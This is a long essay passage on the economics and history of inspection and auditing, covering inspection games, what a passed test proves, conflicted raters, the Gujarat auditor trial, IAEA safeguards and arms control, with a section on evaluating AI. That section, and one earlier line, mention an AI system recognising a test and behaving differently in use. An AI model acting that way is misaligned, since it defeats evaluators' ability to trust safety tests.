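Suppose the inspector in the example announces that she will inspect 40 percent of the time, or very slightly more, and everyone believes her. Firms comply, and she spends an average of 0.4 per firm. Without the commitment, she inspects just as often, but 4 percent of firms violate, and her average loss from inspections and missed violations is 2 per firm. The commitment cuts her loss to a fifth entirely because firms believe she will keep inspecting after she stops finding violations.

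That belief is hard to sustain, because after several clean years every visit looks wasteful and a finance ministry will want to cut the inspector's budget. A law that fixes the number of audits can help. India's data protection rules require certain large data handlers to have an independent audit every year. But a firm that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, so the inspector should announce how often she will inspect and keep the dates secret.

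False alarms make it more valuable for the inspector to commit to a plan, because they punish firms that comply. If 5 percent of inspections of compliant firms wrongly lead to the full loss of 40, the inspector has to visit 43.5 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. In Avenhaus's model of a treaty with false alarms, full compliance isn't an equilibrium when the inspector decides case by case, but it becomes one when she can credibly announce her plan.

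These models assume that everyone weighs what they would gain or lose by cheating. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* concedes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. Many people obey rules out of habit or because they think it right, and for them the inequality overstates how much checking is needed. Some officials dislike the assumption that states might cheat. Avenhaus replies that an analyst can't show that a treaty makes compliance the best choice without working out what a state would get by violating it. This justifies using the assumption to test a treaty's design, but it doesn't make the assumption a good prediction of what most states will do.

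### What a pass proves

A clean result is also evidence, and its strength depends on how often the test would have come out clean anyway. Suppose 10 percent of products of some type are unsafe, and a test detects 60 percent of the unsafe ones but wrongly fails 5 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 products, 100 are unsafe, and 40 of those pass. Of the 900 safe ones, 855 pass. So 40 of the 895 products that pass are unsafe, or about 4.5 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

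P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(pass) = 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.895 ≈ 0.045

If the test detects only 10 percent of unsafe products, 90 of the 100 pass, and the chance that a product that passes is unsafe is 90 in 945, or about 9.5 percent. Customers learn almost nothing from the pass, though the certificate may look the same as one from a better test.

| Risk before the test | Unsafe products the test detects | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
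|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 92% |

All four rows assume a 5 percent false-alarm rate. To reduce a 10 percent risk to one in a thousand, a single test would have to detect more than 99 percent of unsafe products. Passing the 60 percent test a second time would lower the risk from 4.5 to 1.9 percent, but only if the two tests miss unsafe products independently. If the second laboratory uses the same method as the first, its agreement may add no more evidence than that of Goldman's second expert, who agrees with the first whether or not the first is right.

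The risk before the test is the hardest number to estimate. For a new model of car, engineers can estimate it from the record of earlier cars. For a technology without a record, one person may put the risk at 1 percent and another at 50 percent. After the same passed test they will still disagree, with estimates of 0.4 percent and 30 percent.

The detection rate itself also needs evidence. A laboratory can measure it by planting known faults, but this doesn't show how many unfamiliar faults it would miss. The calculation also assumes that the product on sale is the one the laboratory tested, and that it behaves the same way in use as in the test. An AI system that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

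Deterrence can make a passed test stronger evidence of safety. If makers of unsafe products expect heavy penalties for failing, many won't submit them, so a smaller share of the products tested will be unsafe. A mediocre test with serious consequences may therefore leave customers safer than a very good one that companies can fail without loss.

### Credence goods and costly signals

How much buyers can check for themselves depends on what they are buying. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives petrol as an example of a product whose qualities everyone knows, clothes as one that people can inspect before they buy, and wine as one they can judge after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for those whose quality buyers often can't judge even after buying them.

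If a garage fits a new gearbox and the car then runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether a cheap seal would have been enough. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes two risks for the customer, paying for work the expert never did and receiving unnecessary work. If the garage hands over the old gearbox, the driver has evidence that it was replaced, but not that the car needed a new one. An independent diagnosis would help prevent an unnecessary replacement, as would a rule that the garage earns the same profit on either repair.

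For most people near a powerful technology, its safety is a credence quality, meaning one they can't judge even from experience. Someone who has lived beside a chemical plant for ten years without an accident can't tell whether the operator was careful or lucky. If customers can't distinguish careful makers from careless ones, they will pay both the same price, and the careful ones may not recover the cost of their care. Pooling accident reports can solve this for frequent, minor faults, but not for faults that cause a catastrophe the first time they appear.

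A careful maker can try to distinguish itself with a costly signal, an action that would cost a careless maker more than it could gain. Suppose a safe product causes an accident 1 percent of the time and an unsafe one 20 percent, and customers will pay 10 more for a product they believe is safe. A promise to pay 200 for every accident costs the careful maker an average of 2 per product and the careless maker 40. Only the careful maker profits from the promise, so customers can believe that a product sold with it is safe. Any promised payment between 50 and 1,000 would separate the two makers.

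The guarantee is a useful signal only if the maker can pay. If a careless maker would go bankrupt after losing 40, the promise costs it an average of 8, however large the sum in the contract, so it will make the promise too. For a technology that could do more damage than its maker is worth, a guarantee is therefore a weak signal unless an insurer or a government backs it. Spending alone doesn't signal safety either. An expensive research centre costs careful and careless makers about the same, so it mainly shows that the company has money.

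### Raters whom the rated party pays

A maker can also pay someone else to vouch for its product. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the investments they were selling. An analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in April 2007 that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, analyse how such payments affect a rater's incentives.

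In this model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and only bad ones can default. The rater receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The seller then decides whether to pay for publication and won't pay for a bad rating, so the rater earns its fee only if it reports "good". If it does so against its own evidence and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore its future ratings.

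Suppose the rater's signal is right 90 percent of the time, a bad investment defaults 20 percent of the time, and losing its reputation would cost the rater 100. Its expected loss from reporting a bad signal as good is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100, or 18. It reports honestly for a fee of 15 and lies for a fee of 20. This comparison is the deterrence inequality for a violator who keeps the gain. If the default rate falls to 5 percent in a boom, the expected loss drops to 4.5, and the rater lies even for a fee of 15. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, whose work Bolton and colleagues cite, found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

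Competition between raters often makes things worse in the model, because the seller can approach several and publish only the best result. Sophisticated investors allow for this, but trusting ones take the rating at face value, and the seller profits from them. The safety test described earlier has the same weakness. If a maker can take the 60 percent test at three independent laboratories and show customers one pass, the risk after that pass is 8 percent instead of 4.5.

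Bolton and colleagues recommend that sellers pay raters before the verdict, and that raters publish every rating a seller has ordered. Payment in advance removes the reward for a favourable verdict, and publication stops sellers from hiding bad ones. A trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar change in who pays. But a rater whose income no longer depends on the result may also stop spending money on accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues also want regulators to oversee raters' methods.

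The model strengthens reputation as a deterrent by assuming that after a default investors can tell whether the rater lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption somewhat extreme. If investors can't tell, the rater loses less by lying. Their conclusion about competition is also less general than the one about fees, because it depends on having enough trusting investors, and an honest pair of raters still does better than a dishonest monopoly.

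### When inspection exposes secrets

The models so far assume that inspection harms the inspected party only if it is guilty or unlucky. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that rival states seldom limit their weapons because this assumption is false. An inspector who visits a missile base to count warheads also learns how to attack it.

In one model, one state might arm and another wants to monitor it. The more open the first state is, the more likely the other is to detect cheating, and the better the other would do in a war. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the first state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by disarming. If openness didn't endanger the first state's security,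 some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed UN inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office concealed those programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out even after suspending the programmes, whereas the logic of costly signals implies that an innocent party should welcome them. Senior American officials took Saddam's refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, but the case cannot establish that.

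Their other evidence includes agreements that succeeded. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its low military stocks. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept the same inspections. The two sides eventually banned land-based intermediate-range missiles under narrower inspection rules. At one factory a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

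A neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying could in principle remove the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust that the monitor is impartial and that no spy has infiltrated it. NIPP is sceptical for a different reason: it doubts that hostile states will give up weapons they consider essential. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a hostile state can prefer a deal because arming is expensive, but only if the other side would respond when it detected cheating, which NIPP thinks Washington seldom does.

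Coe and Vaynman treat the money spent on monitoring as negligible. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes that cost central. It models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause advanced AI development. Computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so the time a secret project would need to catch up with the frozen leader falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs, and in Gan's main example monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would rule out any agreement.

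Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario and do not account for secrets inspectors might learn. If closer monitoring exposed more secrets, one country might end the inspections while it could still afford them.

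## Experiments on auditors and on people who know they are checked

The models predict that an auditor paid by her client will slant her reports in the client's favor if she loses little by lying. They can't show how often real auditors do this, or whether being checked also changes people in ways the models' payoffs leave out. Researchers have studied both questions in experiments, the largest of which involved factories in Gujarat, a state in western India.

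### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the court's safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

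Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

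The researchers and the regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The other half, the control group, carried on as before. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the treatment factories worked under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
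- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced these visits, which the researchers called backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

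If each visit has a 20 percent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89 percent chance of being backchecked on at least one of them.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked control factories without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73 percent of the control factories at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, and 7 percent above it. The backchecks found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Auditors also failed to report that some factories were very clean, probably because writing down a number slightly below the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

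Across all pollutants, auditors of control factories reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limit, when the true figure was 56 percent, so about 29 percent of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39 percent of the treatment factories as just under the limit for particles, while the backchecks found only 14 percent in that range.

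About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment factories (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

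This result is less secure than the one about honesty. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty control factories also contributed to the overall estimate, which dropped to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters and mostly stayed above it. These factories also faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 50 percent over. Accurate audits changed the factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

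### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every treatment factory got the whole package. The researchers had 473 factories, too few to test each part separately. They also expected some parts not to work on their own. An auditor who is paid more but faces no backchecks can keep inventing numbers. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional backchecks. And an auditor assigned at random still has reason to skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

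Some evidence hints at the effects of individual parts of the treatment. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment factories jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so another change that season could have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at control factories after a recent backcheck on one of their clients there, presumably because they realised such visits could happen.

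A comparison within audit firms helps explain why the package worked. Of the 34 firms active in the second year, 15 worked for both groups of factories, compared with 9 of 42 in the first year. The same firms reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at treatment factories than at control factories. So the new system did more than attract more honest firms. Nor did the extra income make firms more honest in general, because they could have spent it on accurate work for all their clients. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that auditors behaved better only because they knew researchers were studying them. It can't rule out that auditors took more care with the treatment contracts because those paid better and they didn't want to lose them. When the researchers compared audits directly with backchecks, which they could do for far fewer readings, the difference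 within firms was about as large as expected but no longer statistically significant.

All these firms held the regulator's certificate. If a certified firm lies for one client and tells the truth about another, a reader can't use its certificate to decide which report to believe. It would help more to know who chose the auditor, who paid her and whether anyone might repeat her measurements.

A reform in Italy has since provided evidence on random assignment alone. Until 2011 mayors could choose the auditors of their own towns' accounts, but the reform had auditors chosen by lottery instead. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town switched when its current auditor's term expired, which allowed researchers to compare towns before and after the change. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns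 with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they became better at raising taxes. The improvement was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. It was also greater where the auditors had more expertise, so independence may help less if the independent auditors know less. These results are about the towns' finances and are only indirect evidence of the honesty of the audits.

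### Bias that auditors don't notice

An auditor in Gujarat who reported a measurement she had never taken knew that she was lying. But much auditing requires judgement, and a conflict of interest can mislead auditors who are trying to be honest. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this moral seduction because professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become.

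In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five hypothetical cases to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. In one, a company paid $200 million for a football team that kept losing money and recorded $212 million of goodwill, an intangible asset. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounts in 29 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the others. The gap is modest, and the difference between the two groups' own valuations could have been chance. But the groups' instructions differed by only a few words, and these auditors had reason to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent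 form mentioned bias.

A second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased reports. The 112 participants were in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and everyone read the same information about a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter their own valuation and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million chosen by a panel of finance professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

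Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's result, and others hoped that the client would give them more business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect. A third experiment found similar bias among agents on a fixed fee, whether or not they met their clients. In that experiment, 57 percent of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25 percent were right.

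Moore and colleagues conclude that heavier penalties can't correct a bias people don't notice, and that ending the allegiance may be the only cure. If so, the deterrence models miss part of the problem, since the rater in Bolton and colleagues' model knows when it is lying. Moore and colleagues' experiments only partly support their conclusion, because nobody faced prosecution and $3 is a weak incentive to examine one's own bias. Some agents may also have kept to their public figure just to look consistent. The Gujarat trial shows that changing auditors' incentives can make them much more accurate, at least when they report something they can measure. For questions of judgement, a flat fee may not be enough if the auditor still thinks of the company as her client. Random assignment by a third party weakens both the financial tie and the allegiance.

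### The hidden costs of control

Checks also apply to people who would have behaved well without them. Baier feared that examining what trust rests on could destroy it, and economists have studied a similar concern in the laboratory. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired a "principal" with an "agent" who had 120 points. The agent chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

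| Minimum available to the principal | Average given without control | Average given with control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less if the principal imposed the minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 than when the principal chose to, which suggests that they resented the principal's choice more than the restriction.

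The lowest minimum did the most damage, which may have happened because a weak control can offend generous people while getting very little from selfish ones. Suppose four agents in ten give nothing when they are free to choose, and the other six give 40 points each. A minimum of 5 makes the selfish agents give 5 each, but the principal is still worse off than with no minimum if the generous agents each cut their gift by more than about 3 points. With a minimum of 20, they could each cut it by about 13 points before the principal lost anything.

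Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, later repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants in all. They mostly found hidden costs again, but these were usually too small to outweigh what principals gained from control. The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much goodwill a check will destroy, though many people seem to resent control.

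The game also doesn't test verification, because the principal only removes some of the agent's options and never checks whether anything she says is true. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), Belot and Schröder used a task closer to real work, hiring students to identify euro coins. Checking for mistakes improved the students' accuracy only when the penalties were harsh, and it made them less punctual whatever the penalties. The students seem to have retaliated in a part of the job that nobody was monitoring.

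Evidence from Brazil points the other way. The federal government chose towns at random for anti-corruption audits, and Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) found that the audited towns then needed fewer employees to provide the same services. These towns also hired more on merit and less at officials' discretion. The improvements began right away and lasted four to five years. Fear of an audit seems to have improved work beyond the spending the auditors examined.

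### When checking is worth its cost in goodwill

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because the people they studied behaved differently when unchecked. In Gujarat, auditors and factories profited from false reports, which were common, so there was little goodwill to lose. The agents in the laboratory gave away a fifth of their points when nobody required them to give any. A regulator facing a company that would gain a lot from hiding a fault is closer to the situation in Gujarat. The company's engineers may be closer to the laboratory agents, especially if they voluntarily report worries. Treating those engineers as suspects could discourage them from reporting problems that no auditor would have found.

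How the checker chooses whom to check also seems to matter. Neither a random backcheck nor an industry-wide rule implies suspicion of any particular person or company. This may be why the Gujarat and Brazilian schemes caused no visible resentment, though neither study was designed to measure it. Voluntary inspections have the drawback that asking one company to accept a check its rivals escape singles it out, which is much more like the principal's decision in the game.

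### What does not carry over to AI

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because the colleges could measure the same pollutant, at the same outlet, with the same equipment, and because the law set a limit on how much was allowed. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the safety of an AI system. An evaluator can rerun a test and count how often the system helps with a dangerous request, and a large mismatch would expose a company that had invented its results. But if the test misses a danger, the rerun will miss it too, and two evaluators who get the same score may still disagree about whether the system is safe.

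Pollution can't react to being measured, and an unannounced backcheck gives a factory's manager no time to prepare. But an unannounced test may not help with an AI system that can recognise a test from its contents.

The Gujarat researchers could also draw on dozens of audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar factories, and each visit took an auditor about a day. With only a handful of frontier AI companies and few qualified evaluators, a lottery would have few possible pairings. Evaluators may also need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for a similar reason, but these give the auditor more time to grow attached to the client.

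The method carries over best to factual claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it described on the model it released. A second team could check a random sample of those claims if the company had kept the records and let the team see them. Even then, the Gujarat results suggest the company would change its behaviour only if somebody was willing to penalise it for what the team found.

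## The record of long-running inspection systems in weapons, medicines and company accounts

The Gujarat trial ran for two years in one Indian state. Some inspection systems have run for decades, through determined cheating, unpaid bills and wars. Nobody assigned countries or companies to them at random, so their records can't establish cause as a trial can, but they do show how inspection fails when somebody works hard to defeat it. Four systems are useful to compare: those for nuclear material, medicines and company accounts, and the treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

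### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Its oldest method is a kind of stocktaking, in which a country declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with each plant's records, measure some of the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to keep track of it between visits.

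IAEA inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity", which the agency's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. How soon inspectors need to notice a theft depends on how fast a country could turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary's estimate is 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

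Inspectors usually measure only a sample. Suppose a store has 200 containers and a thief would have to empty ten of them to collect a significant quantity. The glossary lists 20, 50 and 90 percent as common targets for the detection probability. Inspectors would have to open 5, 14 or 41 randomly chosen containers to reach these targets, assuming they recognise every emptied container they open. If their instruments fail to detect a convincing dummy half the time, opening 41 containers gives them only about a two-thirds chance of discovering the theft. The experts who proposed numerical targets in 1977 called them provisional guidelines rather than requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

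However well the inspectors sample, stocktaking can only reveal a shortage of material that somebody has declared.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had already joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections when, in 1982, it began secret work on electromagnetic separation, a way of enriching uranium that the United States had used in the Second World War. Much of this work took place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited two reactors. Davis and Kay, two of the later inspectors, reported in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the programme eventually employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

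The inspectors at Tuwaitha were checking declared material, and the rules for routine visits limited them to agreed points. The IAEA had the authority to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so in any country, and no government had given it grounds to do so in Iraq. It also had a policy of not dealing with intelligence agencies. The agencies might not have helped much, because they and most outside experts had dismissed electromagnetic separation as too inefficient for anyone to try.

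Even the declared material was less secure than it appeared. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq later admitted planning to divert its safeguarded highly enriched uranium after a routine inspection in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. The Allied bombing interrupted the plan. A violator in Dresher's inspection game has the same opportunity after the inspector has visited.

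After the Gulf War the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and governments supplied them with intelligence. At first the inspectors gave at least six hours' notice, and Iraq blocked or deceived them each time. On 23 June 1991 they photographed crates through the fence of a military site but couldn't get in. When Iraq admitted them three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived without warning at another compound, at Fallujah, which Davis and Kay believe no on-site inspectors had done before. The guards kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Colleagues drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. The trucks were carrying parts of the equipment for separating uranium. A defector who said he had worked on the project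 as an electrical engineer had already helped the inspectors work out what to look for.

At full capacity, one Iraqi plant could have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost a war, and with the help of a defector and foreign intelligence. Few countries would accept in peacetime the kind of inspections imposed on Iraq after its defeat.

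### Looking for what nobody declared

Experience in Iraq and North Korea had shown that safeguards worked well on declared nuclear material but were poorly equipped to find anything undeclared, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement meant to close this gap. A country that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can visit certain other places at 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium, which are hard to clean away completely. On such visits in Iran, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places the country had never declared, the IAEA's director general told the board in 2025.

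Richard Hooper, a senior safeguards official, explained in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that the agency now tested the hypothesis that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. If the agency finds no contrary evidence, it has no reason to reject the hypothesis, but it hasn't proved it. The agency's strongest finding, called the "broader conclusion", is that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. By June 2026 the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others with an Additional Protocol in force, according to the EU (2026).

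Countries can choose whether to adopt the Additional Protocol, so inspectors can use its powers to look for hidden sites only if the country that might be hiding them agrees. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

### Iran since the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Seventeen months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

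Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stockpile contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the board in June, says that the agency can no longer give any information about the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Satellite pictures have shown vehicles around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they can't show what is inside.

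In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on a way to restart inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's November meeting. Western governments told the board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the other sites.

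Iran says that normal inspections would conflict with its "essential security considerations". Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can help an attacker, so this objection is hard to dismiss. But a government secretly building a bomb would give the same reason, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of whether Iran is building one. Whatever the bombing did to Iran's capacity to make a weapon, it also left inspectors without their earlier knowledge of the nuclear material. UN sanctions resolutions were back in effect by November 2025, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025), but Iran hasn't reopened the sites to inspectors.

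The agency is also short of money. In June 2026 it could pay for its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members hadn't paid that year's contributions, according to another statement by the EU (2026). Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, blame mainly the United States and China, which together owe 45 percent of the budget and increasingly pay late. Governments also make voluntary payments for work they particularly want done, which Carlson and Tilemann warn can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. The sanction for late payers is mild, because a member loses its vote only after falling more than two years behind.

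### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain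 in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and a team of American and Russian researchers later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the 2001 draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations. The United States argued that the inspections would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. It rejected the draft that July, and the negotiations collapsed.

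Many opponents of the protocol believe that no version of it could have worked. A fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine. Counting stocks is of little use because a country can keep a legal vial in a freezer and grow a stockpile from it when it wants one. Staff can sterilise a plant before inspectors arrive. And if violations are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose inspectors visit 5,000 sites, five of which are breaking the rules, and their tests catch half of the violators but wrongly flag 1 percent of the innocent sites. They will accuse two or three guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones.

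The evidence partly supports this argument. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense in a civilian programme, but their hosts denied any weapons work and the visitors couldn't prove otherwise. In Iraq, UN inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have given them, yet they needed four years to get the country to admit it had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely by stocktaking. Iraq had imported many tonnes more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could have needed, and it couldn't explain where they had gone.

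So the opponents are probably right that inspectors could never have been nearly as confident in a country's compliance as the IAEA is in its counts of declared plutonium. Inspections might still have been useful against a large programme. One the size of the Soviet Union's would have had to keep what tens of thousands of people did and bought consistent with a false declaration. A small programme in one laboratory would have been much easier to hide.

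### Medicines after 1962

In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling it if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. To judge whether the drug worked, doctors relied mostly on the maker's reputation and their own judgement.

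That changed after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, and to wait for the agency's explicit approval. Thalidomide was an odd argument for testing efficacy, because the drug's problem was safety. But the scandal gave Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug companies' prices and advertising for years, the votes to pass the law.

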